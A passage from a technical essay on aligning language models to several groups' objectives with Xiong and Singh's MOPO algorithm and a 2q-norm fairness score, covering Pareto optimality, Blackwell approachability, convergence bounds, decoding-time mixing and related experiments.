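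A policy can be Pareto optimal over objectives without being Pareto optimal over groups. For example, the vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) can both be Pareto optimal over objectives, but if every group uses the geometric mean with equal weights, they all rate the first at 0.40 and the second at 0.50.

The policy chosen by the 2q-norm score does not always meet the stricter standard. In the earlier example, where the threshold is set too high, the chosen policy has rewards of (0.44, 0.62). No other policy raises one of these rewards without lowering the other, but the only group in the example would prefer (0.50, 0.50).

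At any finite q, the score guarantees that no other policy reduces one group's shortfall without increasing another's. As q goes to infinity, only the largest shortfall counts, so shortfalls of (0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.1) tie. At q = 2 with equal group weights, the second pair scores lower, 0.42 against 0.46. A large finite q is therefore safer than using the maximum.

### What weighted sums can reach

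Weighted sums can also select fair policies when the model's choices are random. Mixing two policies gives a reward vector at least as good as the average of theirs, so the frontier never curves inward. Every point on the frontier therefore has a straight line that touches the frontier there without crossing it, and the line's slope gives weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum.

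Qiu and colleagues prove that, with randomised policies and no KL penalty, the policies obtainable with positive weights are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. The exception for deterministic policies is narrower than it looks, because a language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still favour one objective on half the prompts and the other on the rest. Without a penalty, a mixture needs only a few policies. For a related class of decision problems, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough for K objectives.

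The 2q-norm therefore adds no new Pareto optimal policies but provides another way to choose among them, with q and the targets determining the weights. Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle, so the squares of the two rewards sum to 1. Group A has 90% of the group weight and wants the first reward to be 1, while group B has 10% and wants the second to be 1.

| Rule | First reward | Second reward | Weight on the first reward that selects the same policy |
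|---|---|---|---|
| weighted sum by group size | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| q = 1 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| q = 2 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| q to infinity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

A developer who already knew that 0.57 was the right weight could use a weighted sum and get the same model as at q = 2. But the right weight depends on the shape of the frontier, which nobody knows before training. Xiong and Singh's algorithm in effect finds suitable weights by solving a series of weighted-sum problems.

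Weighted sums have a more serious problem when the frontier is flat. If the reachable vectors are (x, 1 − x), unequal weights select one end of the line, and equal weights give every point the same total. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with mixtures of two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). They prefer to minimise the largest weighted distance from the best attainable rewards, because different weights then select different points on the line. Minimising the 2q-norm distance also selects an interior point, as it did for the majority and the minority in Example 1.

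The KL penalty curves a flat frontier slightly, so a weighted sum has a unique optimum, but small changes in the weights can move it a long way. If the starting model gives two answers with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, then with β = 0.1, weights of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 on the first reward give the first answer a share of 50%, 73%, 88% and 98%. With β = 0.01, a weight of 0.51 already gives it 88%. The distance objective with q = 1 and a negligible penalty is less sensitive, since changing a group weight from 0.50 to 0.60 moves the share only from 50% to 60%.

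### Fair on average or fair in each response

Mixing policies can make a model fair on average even if it never gives a balanced answer. For example, a model whose responses earn rewards of (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) otherwise has expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5). Its worst expected reward is therefore 0.5, although the worst reward in each response is 0.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to apply a power mean. *Scalarised expected returns* averages each reward first, then takes the power mean of those averages. *Expected scalarised returns* takes the power mean of each outcome first, then averages the results. The table uses both methods to compare the alternating model with a model that always gives (0.45, 0.45).

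| Within-group exponent p | Alternating model, rewards averaged first | Alternating model, each response judged first | Balanced model, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| minus infinity | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |

At p = 1, it makes no difference whether we average over responses before or after combining the objectives, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of weighted sums. At every lower p in the table, which model is better depends on the order. Combining the objectives for each response first can never give the higher result, because the power mean is concave.

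Xiong and Singh use both orders. Their introduction defines the aggregate reward for a single response, but their algorithm works with S(π), which contains expected rewards. Switching between the two changes both the problem and the method. With p = −∞ and c = 0.5, the alternating model has zero shortfall when measured by its expected rewards, but each of its responses lies 0.5 from the target set. The balanced model has a shortfall of 0.07 by either measure.

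*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses nearly the same example and judges each outcome separately, so that a policy does not count as fair when every episode is unfair. It notes that this is harder to compute. Kim and colleagues recommend judging single outcomes when one run matters most, and averages when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate.

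*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes judging each step from judging a complete sequence, a choice that also arises in conversations. If four turns alternate between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the conversation earns (2, 2) in total. The minimum of the totals is 2, but the minimum for each turn is 0, so the four minimums add up to 0.

Average rewards cannot show which kind of fairness a model has. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that even a full trade-off curve of average results cannot show this, and that any difference must appear in the distribution across episodes. A developer could check for a difference by counting the responses in which some reward falls below a minimum.

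### Diamond's objection and its limits

The main argument for judging expectations comes from Diamond (1967), who argued against Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that when A and B have equal claims to one good, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to A. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* cites draft lotteries as evidence that people care about this kind of fairness.

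Critics reply that if a toss is fairer than giving the good to A, then once A has won, another toss should be fairer still, and so on without end. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that after the first toss, B has already had an equal chance. Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the natural one that gives people their genes and circumstances. Epstein and Segal answer that randomising helps only when the options are still equally good after accounting for what chance has already decided.

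Epstein and Segal then work out which welfare functions fit Diamond's view. They assume that when people disagree about which of two equally good options is better, society prefers a mixture of the two to either one alone. They also assume that mixing two equally good options in the proportions 1 to 3 is as good as mixing them 3 to 1. Together with standard conditions, these assumptions imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities.

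The 2q-norm fits this result at q = 1 when each group cares about one objective, all groups miss their targets and the KL penalty is negligible. The squared score is then quadratic, because it is a weighted sum of squared gaps. Higher exponents violate the condition on proportions. For example, at q = 2, with two equally weighted groups and targets of 1, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.159, 0.159) both score 0.841. Mixing them 3 to 1 gives 0.81, but mixing them 1 to 3 gives 0.79. Diamond's preference for mixing still holds, but an equal mixture is not always best.

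An equal chance of a favourable answer is worth more to frequent users because their results even out. If each answer favours one of two groups at random, someone who asks 100 questions will almost always get between 40 and 60 favourable answers, while someone who asks a single question gets either one or none.

Diamond's argument also concerns people, who can have equal claims to a good, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness have no claims. A useless answer to one user does not make a dangerous answer to another acceptable. This supports judging groups by their expected outcomes, where q applies, but judging each response individually across objectives, where p applies.

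A developer could do both by computing each group's power mean for every response, averaging those means across responses, and using the gap between that average and c as the group's shortfall. The alternating model would then score badly with any group that has a low p, while groups could still take turns. This would be harder to compute because each group's reward would no longer be a weighted sum of the objectives. The developer therefore could not build the model by combining policies trained separately on each objective, as Xiong and Singh's practical algorithm does.

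## The projection algorithm and what a larger q costs

Xiong and Singh use multi-objective projection optimisation (MOPO) to find the policy with the best 2q-norm score. The algorithm replaces one hard problem with a series of ordinary weighted-sum problems, and changes the weights each time according to which groups are still short of their targets.

### One round of the algorithm

MOPO starts from a reward vector z that some policy reaches, such as the starting model's. Round t then has five steps.

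1. Find the point of each group's target set nearest to z, which gives the shortfall dₙ. Write uₙ for the arrow of length one that points from z toward that point.
2. Combine the arrows into a single direction:

   λ = Σₙ ζₙ · (dₙ / D_q)^(2q−1) · uₙ

3. Find the policy with the highest weighted sum of rewards, using the entries of λ as weights.
4. Estimate that policy's reward vector from sampled responses.
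5. Replace z with the average of the reward vectors from rounds 1 to t.

The preprint's pseudocode omits the division by t in the last step, apparently by a slip.

The formula in step 2 is Equation (10) in Xiong and Singh's paper, and it gives the direction in which the score falls fastest. To see this, start from D_q^(2q) = Σₙ ζₙdₙ^(2q). Moving z straight toward the nearest acceptable point shortens dₙ by the distance moved, so the gradient of dₙ is −uₙ. Differentiating both sides gives

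2q · D_q^(2q−1) · ∇D_q = −2q · Σₙ ζₙ · dₙ^(2q−1) · uₙ

Dividing by 2q · D_q^(2q−1) leaves ∇D_q = −λ.

No entry of λ is negative, so dividing λ by the sum of its entries gives weights w₁ to wₘ that sum to one. This does not change which policy is best. Every entry of the reward vector carries the same drift penalty, so step 3 is ordinary RLHF on the reward w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ, with the usual β.

For the consensus goal, step 1 finds the nearest point in the region where all the target sets overlap. This gives a single arrow, which is λ.

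### Two rounds by hand

In Example 1, with q = 2 and a negligible drift penalty, groups A (weight 0.9) and B (weight 0.1) share the rewards as (x, 1 − x). Each group wants its own entry to be 1, and the best split is x = 0.675. The algorithm starts from (0.5, 0.5).

In round 1, the nearest acceptable points are (1, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Both shortfalls and the score are 0.5. The arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives λ = (0.9, 0.1). With these weights, the best policy serves only A and earns (1, 0), which is now the average.

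In round 2, A has no shortfall and B has a shortfall of 1. The score is 0.56, and λ = (0, 0.56). The best policy serves only B and yields (0, 1), which brings the average back to (0.5, 0.5).

Over the next eight rounds, the first entry of the average is 0.667, 0.750, 0.600, 0.667, 0.714, 0.625, 0.667 and 0.700. The score after ten rounds is 0.421, and the lowest possible score is 0.419.

The algorithm chooses (1, 0) whenever the average is below the best split and (0, 1) whenever it is above. Round t moves the average by at most 1/t, so after T rounds the average is within 1/T of the best split. This holds at every q, so a higher exponent requires no extra rounds in this example.

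### The origin in Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell's 1956 paper *An Analog of the Minimax Theorem for Vector Payoffs* studied a repeated game in which each round produces a vector payoff that depends on the choices of a player and an opponent. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* defines a closed convex set as approachable if the player can drive the distance between the average payoff and the set to zero, whatever the opponent does.

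*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) describes Blackwell's strategy in two steps. The player first finds a flat boundary that separates the target set from the average payoff so far, then plays an action whose payoff always falls on the target's side. Blackwell's condition is that such an action exists for every direction the boundary could face. Each round then involves only one number, the payoff's component perpendicular to the boundary.

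A short calculation shows why this works. Let z be the average after t rounds, w the nearest point of the target set, d the distance between them and s the next payoff. The new average differs from w by

(t · (z − w) + (s − w)) / (t + 1)

The squared length of the numerator is t²d² plus a cross term plus |s − w|². The cross term is zero or negative because s lies on the target's side of the boundary. If |s − w| never exceeds R, then (t + 1)² times the new squared distance is at most t²d² + R². After T rounds, the distance is therefore at most R/√T. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) describes this rate as optimal.

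Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations and the player has to learn these effects. Their algorithm projects the average return onto the target set, uses the resulting direction to turn the vector of returns into a single number, and plans one episode using that number. MOPO follows the same pattern without an opponent.

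Blackwell's condition often fails in MOPO's setting, because groups may demand more than any model can deliver. Yu and colleagues' algorithm handles this case. If the target set becomes approachable once expanded by a distance δ, the algorithm ends up within δ of the set, plus an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes. It doesn't need δ as an input. They measured error only by Euclidean distance to one set and left other measures as an open question. Equation (10) extends their approach to a weighted combination of distances to several sets.

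Yu and colleagues also offer a version without projections, which adjusts the direction in small steps. This would save MOPO little computation, because projecting a list of two or ten numbers takes almost none compared with sampling from a language model.

### A shortcut for each round

With a KL penalty, a developer can train one policy per objective and combine these policies in step 3, which saves the compute of another training run for every new set of weights. As in ordinary RLHF, the best policy for objective i alone, πᵢ, is proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β).

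Raise each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiply them together. The weights sum to one, so the factors of π₀ combine into a single π₀, and the exponents add up to (w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ)/β. After rescaling, the product is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum:

π_w(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^(w₁) · … · πₘ(y | x)^(wₘ)

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned this identity into a method called multi-objective decoding, or MOD. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The helpfulness model gives them probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the harmlessness model gives them 5%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the product gives 30%, 40% and 30%. The middle answer becomes the most likely because neither model gives it a low probability. Choosing one of the two models at random would give it only 25%.

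Xiong and Singh use this kind of shortcut so that their practical algorithm needs almost no training once the single-objective policies exist. Solving the formula for rᵢ gives β · log(πᵢ/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, so a trained policy can also replace a reward model. The developer must still fix those constants before setting thresholds.

The exact product is impractical for long answers, since rescaling it means summing over every possible response. Shi and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the models' probabilities for the next token and choosing the token with the highest product, one token at a time. Suppose both models assign equal probability to openings X and Y. After X, one model writes *a* with 99% probability and the other writes *b* with 99% probability, while after Y both always write *c*. With equal weights, a response sampled from the exact product begins with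 X only 17% of the time, because the models' probabilities differ so much after X, but the token-by-token rule treats the two openings as tied.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments with three equally weighted objectives, MOD achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than parameter averaging did. It did worse than full retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. It also needs several models in memory at once, and they must share a tokenizer.

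Shi and colleagues note that they cannot measure the KL divergence of greedy MOD because it does not yield a policy to sample from. Every entry of MOPO's reward vector S(π) includes a KL penalty, so a developer who uses greedy MOD inside MOPO must either leave the penalty out of the shortfalls or approximate it, for example by sampling tokens from the rescaled product instead of always taking the most likely one.

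### What the convergence theorems promise

Xiong and Singh prove one theorem for each goal. Both theorems bound the gap between the result after T rounds and the best achievable value, with a separate term for errors in the learned rewards.

| Theorem | Goal | Error from stopping after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | distance to the region that satisfies every group | of order T^(−1/2) |
| 5.2 | 2q-norm score | of order T^(−1/(2q)) |

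The rates agree at q = 1. Under Theorem 5.2, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds at q = 1, 10,000 times as many at q = 2 and 1,000,000 times as many at q = 3. If the algorithm really needed that many rounds, exponents above 1 would hardly be practical, and developers could not get most of the fairness available from raising q.

The rate is slow because of how the proof extends Blackwell's calculation from squares to the power 2q. The proof expands |x + y|^(2q), where x is the gap accumulated so far and y is the new round's contribution, and bounds the leftover terms in each round by a multiple of T^(2q−2). Over T rounds these terms add up to order T^(2q−1), so dividing by T^(2q) leaves an error of order 1/T in the 2q-th power of the score. Taking the 2q-th root gives an error of order T^(−1/(2q)) in the score itself.

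This reasoning overestimates the error whether or not the targets conflict. If they conflict, the score stays well above zero, so an error of 1/T in its 2q-th power gives an error of about the same order in the score. If they don't conflict, the average gap shrinks during training, and the leftover terms are smaller than the proof assumes.

The preprint's proof also has a wrong coefficient in the first-order term of the expansion. The term appears as 2⟨x, y⟩|x|^(2q−2), where ⟨x, y⟩ is the dot product, but the leading 2 should be 2q. The two coefficients agree only at q = 1. The argument below does not use this expansion.

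### A faster rate for the same algorithm

A different proof shows that MOPO converges much faster than Theorem 5.2 suggests if it solves each weighted-sum problem exactly. Let F be half the squared score, ½D_q², and let R be the largest distance between two reachable reward vectors. The gradient of F is −D_q · λ, so λ points in the direction of steepest descent. Each round of MOPO finds the reachable vector furthest in that direction and moves the average part of the way toward it. This is a conditional-gradient, or Frank-Wolfe, method.

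1. *F curves gently.* Move z by a small vector h and hold each group's nearest acceptable point fixed. Differentiating F twice shows that its curvature along h is at most

   (2q − 1) · |h|² · Σₙ ζₙdₙ^(2q−2) / D_q^(2q−2)

   The last fraction never exceeds 1, because a power mean with exponent 2q − 2 is never larger than one with exponent 2q. The true shortfalls are never longer than the distances to the fixed points, so

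   F(z + h) ≤ F(z) + ∇F(z) · h + ½(2q − 1)|h|²

   In other words, the gradient of F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2q − 1, which limits how quickly it can change.

2. *Each round makes progress.* Let Eₜ be the amount by which F exceeds its lowest reachable value after round t. Because F is convex, moving all the way to the best vector would reduce F by at least Eₜ₋₁ if F were a straight line. MOPO moves 1/t of the way, so

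   Eₜ ≤ (1 − 1/t) · Eₜ₋₁ + (2q − 1)R² / (2t²)

3. *The errors add up slowly.* Multiplying by t gives tEₜ ≤ (t − 1)Eₜ₋₁ + (2q − 1)R²/(2t). Summing over T rounds gives

   T · E_T ≤ ½(2q − 1)R² · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) ≤ ½(2q − 1)R² · (1 + ln T)

4. *Return to the score.* Write D* for the lowest score that any policy reaches. Since F is half the squared score,

   D_q ≤ D* + R · √((2q − 1)(1 + ln T)/T)

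The error is of order √(q log T / T). The exponent q now affects only a constant factor, not the power of T. The argument still holds with the KL penalty, because the penalty's convexity keeps the mixture's score no higher than that of the average vector.

The middle column of the table below gives the factor by which the number of rounds must grow to reduce the error tenfold under Theorem 5.2. The last column gives the total number of rounds that guarantees an error of at most 0.1R under the new bound.

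| q | Growth in rounds for a tenfold reduction, Theorem 5.2 | Total rounds for an error of 0.1R, new bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 760 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 4,700 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 21,000 |

At q = 12, which nearly minimises the largest shortfall when the smallest group weight is 0.1, the new bound requires only about 34 times as many rounds as at q = 1. As q goes to infinity, the bound becomes useless because the maximum of several distances has corners where its gradient jumps.

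If the targets conflict, D* is above zero and the result improves further. The difference between two squares is the difference between the numbers times their sum, so step 3 also gives

D_q − D* ≤ (2q − 1)R² · (1 + ln T) / (2D* · T)

For Example 1 with q = 2 and 1,000 rounds, the first bound on the error is 0.22 and this one is 0.06. Both are far above the actual error, which is below 0.00001.

The main ingredients of this proof were published a decade before MOPO. Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, studied a learner who chooses among options with unknown vector payoffs to maximise a concave function of the average payoff. They proved that, for a smooth function, the optimisation error is at most b · log(2T)/(2T), where b measures curvature. Setting the function to −F and b to (2q − 1)R² gives almost the same bound as step 3. They did not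 consider the 2q-norm, but their theorem covers it once its curvature is known. They also showed that, for the distance to a single set, the conditional-gradient method has essentially the same structure as Blackwell's strategy.

*An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) also proves a fast rate. The error of Blackwell's strategy is of order log T / T when the target set is bounded and has a smooth boundary. Target sets in MOPO are unbounded above, and those for p = −∞ have corners, so this theorem does not apply directly.

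A developer could also remove the logarithm by giving later rounds more weight. A standard choice is to move the average by 2/(t + 1) in round t instead of 1/t, which reduces the error in F to order q/T.

### Inexact answers and imperfect data

MOD's token-by-token rule and ordinary training both solve the weighted-sum problems only approximately. If each policy's weighted sum, with the entries of −∇F as weights, is at most ε below the best possible, this adds ε/t to the inequality in step 2. It also adds ε to the final bound on E_T, and this term neither grows nor shrinks with more rounds.

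*Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* addresses a harder version of this problem, in which finding the best action may be computationally infeasible even to within a small error. It sets a different approachability goal and still obtains a rate of order 1/√T. MOPO's problem is easier because the exact answer has a known formula and only its normalisation is intractable.

Errors in the rewards are a separate matter. Cousins gives a bound on how accurately a sample can estimate malfare. With N groups, n samples from each and losses between 0 and r, the estimate has an error of at most

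r · √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For losses between 0 and 1, two groups and 1,000 samples from each, the error is at most 0.047 with 95% probability. With ten groups, the limit is 0.055. The exponent does not appear in the formula, so the same bound covers every malfare function with an exponent of at least 1.

The reason is that a power mean with an exponent of at least 1 never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. The same property protects the 2q-norm score. If the learned rewards give every policy's expected reward on each of m objectives to within ε, then:

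- the estimated reward vector lies within √m · ε of the true one;
- each group's shortfall is off by at most √m · ε, because the distance to a set cannot change by more than the point moves;
- the score is off by at most √m · ε at every q;
- the policy with the lowest estimated score has a true score within 2√m · ε of the best.

The assumption about every policy is hard to satisfy because training may move a model toward responses unlike those in the data. The KL penalty limits how far the model can move.

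Welfare functions can be much less stable. If two equally weighted groups have utilities of 1 and 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.1. Underestimating the second utility by 0.01 reduces the estimated mean to zero.

However, a bound that is the same for every exponent can hide the source of the risk. Cousins's version assumes equally many samples from each group, but in practice a small minority is likely to supply less data. Suppose a group has 1% of the weight, and the developer's estimate of its shortfall is off by 0.3 while the estimates for the other groups are exact. The score can then be off by at most 0.3 · 0.01^(1/(2q)).

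| q | Largest possible error in the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| infinity | 0.30 |

The error is largest when this group is the only one short of its target. As q rises, the result depends more on the data about whichever group seems worst served. Xiong and Singh assume that groups share the same reward functions, which helps because comparisons from every group can be used to learn them. The developer still has to learn or ask for each group's weights, exponent and threshold separately.

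### One policy or a mixture

Xiong and Singh's theorems concern an average over rounds, so the theoretical version of MOPO returns a mixture of policies. For each response, the model samples one of the T policies at random and follows it. After the ten rounds in the worked example, the mixture uses the policy that serves only A 70% of the time and the one that serves only B 30% of the time, so each response serves only A or only B.

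Storing the mixture is easy with MOD, since each policy is a list of weights for the same single-objective models. Testing and explaining it are harder, because its behaviour differs from response to response for no reason a user could see. In the example, a developer who kept only the last policy to avoid this would leave the minority with nothing, because that policy's rewards are (1, 0).

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) examine this gap between the average and the last policy in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They study a related problem, in which a developer maximises a weighted sum of some rewards while keeping the others above fixed thresholds. Common methods alternate between improving the policy and raising the weight on any reward below its threshold. Their guarantees generally cover only the average over training,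 but developers deploy the final model.

Li and colleagues illustrate the failure with a game in which one player chooses x to increase the product xy and the other chooses y to decrease it. The solution is (0, 0). If both players adjust their numbers simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, the point (x, y) spirals away from the solution, and its distance grows by a factor of √1.01 each round. After 100 rounds, the point is about 64% farther away than at the start.

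Their remedy makes each update twice, first to predict where the policy and weights are heading and then to take a corrected step. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum when the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

This guarantee does not apply to the 2q-norm score, because the guarantee requires some policy to exceed every threshold by some margin, and q matters only when no policy can satisfy every group.

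MOPO's own last policy does converge if β is positive, the targets conflict, each round solves its weighted-sum problem exactly and the number of possible responses is finite:

1. The score of the average vector approaches D*, by the bound above.
2. The gradient of a smooth convex function is the same at every reachable point where the function is lowest. The direction λ therefore settles at some λ*, which is not zero because D* is above zero.
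3. With a positive β, each set of weights has exactly one best policy, and this policy changes continuously with the weights. The policies of successive rounds therefore approach the best policy for λ*.
4. The policy with the lowest score must also be the best policy for λ*. Otherwise, moving slightly toward a better one would lower the score.

This result does not cover the worked example, because the penalty there is negligible. Convergence can also be slow when β is small, because the best policy is then very sensitive to the weights.

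The practical version of MOPO averages the directions instead of the policies and uses the averaged weights to build one policy with MOD. This is sound in the long run under the four conditions for convergence, because if λ settles, so does its average. After a limited number of rounds, however, the single policy can be very different from the mixture. In the worked example, scaling each of the ten directions to sum to one and averaging them gives a weight of 0.54 on the first reward. With a negligible penalty, the best policy for that weight serves only the majority, while the mixture gives the minority 30% of the responses. At β = 0.1, if the starting model gives each group's preferred answer equally often, the policy for the same weight gives the majority's answer 69% of the time. The theorems cover only the mixture, so a developer should compute the single policy's 2q-norm score before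 relying on it.

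## What experiments have measured

Xiong and Singh tested their method on a language model and showed how closely the algorithm can approach a target. They never varied q, so evidence about whether changing it favours the worst-off group has to come from experiments on related methods.

### Reaching one group's target

Xiong and Singh used a version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been tuned on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human comparisons between responses. Three off-the-shelf reward models scored its responses for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. MOPO ran for seven rounds and estimated each reward from 100 samples.

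The main tests used one group with p = 0.5 and five sets of objective weights for each of two pairs of objectives. The table shows the distances to the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness, weighted equally.

| Method | How it combines the objectives | Distance to the target set |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | changes the weights each round according to the remaining shortfall | 0.015 |
| rewarded soups | averages the parameters of models trained on one objective each | 0.078 |
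| MOD | multiplies those models' probabilities, with fixed weights | 0.103 |
| direct aggregation | trains on the power mean of each response's rewards | 1.314 |

If both rewards fall equally short of the nearest acceptable point, a distance of 0.015 means that each is about 0.01 too low. Each would be 0.055 too low with rewarded soups and 0.93 too low with direct aggregation.

MOPO came closest in all five rows for harmlessness and helpfulness, and in four of five for harmlessness and humour. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single row, because an average of 100 samples is fairly noisy. If the rewards of individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.05, which is almost as large as the difference between MOPO and rewarded soups in the table.

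The comparison also favours MOPO, the only one of the four methods that trains on the distance used to evaluate them. Rewarded soups and MOD apply fixed weights and do not use the threshold. Direct aggregation scores each response separately, although the test measures average rewards. It also clips negative rewards to zero, so it cannot distinguish a response that scores −2 on an objective from one that scores −0.1. Some of its large distance may therefore arise because it optimises a different quantity from the one tested.

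The small distances measured in the tests suggest that the practical algorithm can work well after very few rounds, which the theory does not establish. After seven rounds, the faster bound derived for MOPO still allows an error of up to 0.65R at q = 1, where R is the largest distance between two reachable reward vectors. That bound also applies only to a mixture of policies, whereas the practical algorithm builds a single policy.

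MOPO did less well at raising the worst objective. On harmlessness and humour, max-min RLHF, which trains directly on the lowest reward, reached a minimum of 1.146, about 4% above MOPO's 1.097. Xiong and Singh themselves use the minimum as the criterion for this comparison. Setting the threshold c above the attainable level could produce a gap of this size. With c = 1.3, one of the values in their paper, and a best attainable minimum of 1.146, the theory guarantees MOPO a minimum of only 1.08. MOPO can still require less computation, because it reuses the single-objective models when the developer changes the aggregation.

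None of these tests can reveal anything about q. With a single group, the 2q-norm score is simply that group's distance, whatever the exponent.

### A geometric mean in place of a sum

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, also trained a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to serve both the user and the model itself. The user's welfare, U, depends on answer quality, length and the time spent reasoning. The model's welfare, L, depends on quality, length and how well it analyses the conversation as a game. Training rewards the geometric mean √(UL), which is the power mean with an exponent of zero and a Cobb-Douglas function in economics.

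Zhu and colleagues prefer the geometric mean to a linear reward because it directs training toward the worse-off side. For example, at welfare levels of 0.9 and 0.3, a small gain for the worse-off side raises the geometric mean three times as much as the same gain for the better-off side.

The training questions covered mathematics, writing, ambiguous requests and safety. Compared with baselines, the complete method raised social welfare by 7.2% and answer quality by 4.9% on these four kinds of data. On three other datasets, the gains were 10.5% and 7.4%. User satisfaction rose by 11.3% in a study with human ratings.

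The training also teaches the model to write out a table of payoffs before answering, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the geometric mean. The two welfare measures also overlap heavily, with quality and length making up 70% of U and 60% of L. A response with full marks on everything except the game analysis would have U = 1 and L = 0.6. Its geometric mean would be 0.77 and its average 0.80, so a linear reward would treat it almost the same way.

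The experiment supports the general idea behind the 2q-norm of rewarding balance, but it is more relevant to p than to q. It has no thresholds, and its second party is a set of scoring rules that the researchers chose, not a group of people with competing demands.

### Two groups but no exponent

Xiong and Singh ran tests with two groups, but used the consensus goal, which has no exponent q. The baseline ended closer to the target in 3 of 10 rows, so MOPO won at most seven. If each row were a coin toss, MOPO would win seven or more 17% of the time.

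Half of this evidence effectively concerns only one group. In the harmlessness and helpfulness test, the second group's target set is the entire region of non-negative rewards. That region contains the first group's target set, so the second group has no effect on the goal.

Switching this test to the 2q-norm would not have helped. As long as the rewards are non-negative, the second group has no shortfall, so the score is the first group's distance multiplied by a constant, and the same policy minimises it at every q.

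A test of the exponent would need at least two groups whose targets no available policy can meet at the same time. The developer would hold the targets and weights fixed, train at several values of q, and report each group's shortfall. With MOPO this should take fairly little compute, since the single-objective models can be reused at every q. The test would also show whether the practical algorithm, which returns one policy, shifts from serving the majority to equalising the shortfalls as q increases, as predicted.

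### Which objectives conflict

Such a test also needs objectives that compete. If one policy gives the highest reward on every objective, it minimises every group's shortfall, so it is optimal for every value of q. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied how to recognise competing objectives before training.

Researchers paired helpfulness with each of seven other qualities. For each combination, they calculated the conflict rate, which is the share of response pairs where the two objectives favour different responses. They also calculated a correlation to see whether the starting model's more helpful responses scored higher on the other quality too. They then trained seven-billion-parameter models with several weightings of the two objectives and checked on 400 new prompts whether scores on both had improved.

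| Objective paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctness | 3% | 0.98 | all |
| coherence | 7% | 0.91 | all |
| complexity | 20% | 0.10 | two of five |
| longer answers | 23% | −0.16 | one |
| shorter answers | 77% | 0.16 | none |
| instruction-following | 16% | 0.88 | none |
| honesty | 18% | 0.85 | none |
| truthfulness | 19% | 0.81 | none |

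The first five rows use HelpSteer, a dataset scored by people, and the measures predicted those results well. When helpfulness was paired with correctness, a model trained with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness improved from 0.621 to 0.702 on helpfulness and from 0.636 to 0.706 on correctness. Groups that weight these two qualities differently would therefore have little reason to disagree. Pairing helpfulness with brevity produced a clear trade-off, with low weights on helpfulness giving more concise answers and high weights giving more helpful ones.

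The last three rows use UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. The measures suggested that the objectives were compatible, but every trained model did worse than the starting model on the second objective. Tsoi and Dönmez traced much of this apparent conflict to long, repetitive text. Some models averaged around 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a sequence of four tokens. When the researchers generated answers from the same models with controls on repetition, scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15.

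A developer who saw both scores fall might raise q to share the loss between groups more evenly, even though fixing the repetition would reduce the loss for everyone. Each model in the study came from a single training run, so small differences between weights may not replicate.

Objectives can also conflict without the groups conflicting. Two groups that want the same balance of helpfulness and concision can have identical target sets, and groups with different weights may both be satisfied if their thresholds are low enough. A low conflict rate can therefore show that the exponent is unlikely to matter, but a high rate does not show that it will.

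### When the worst-off group is also small

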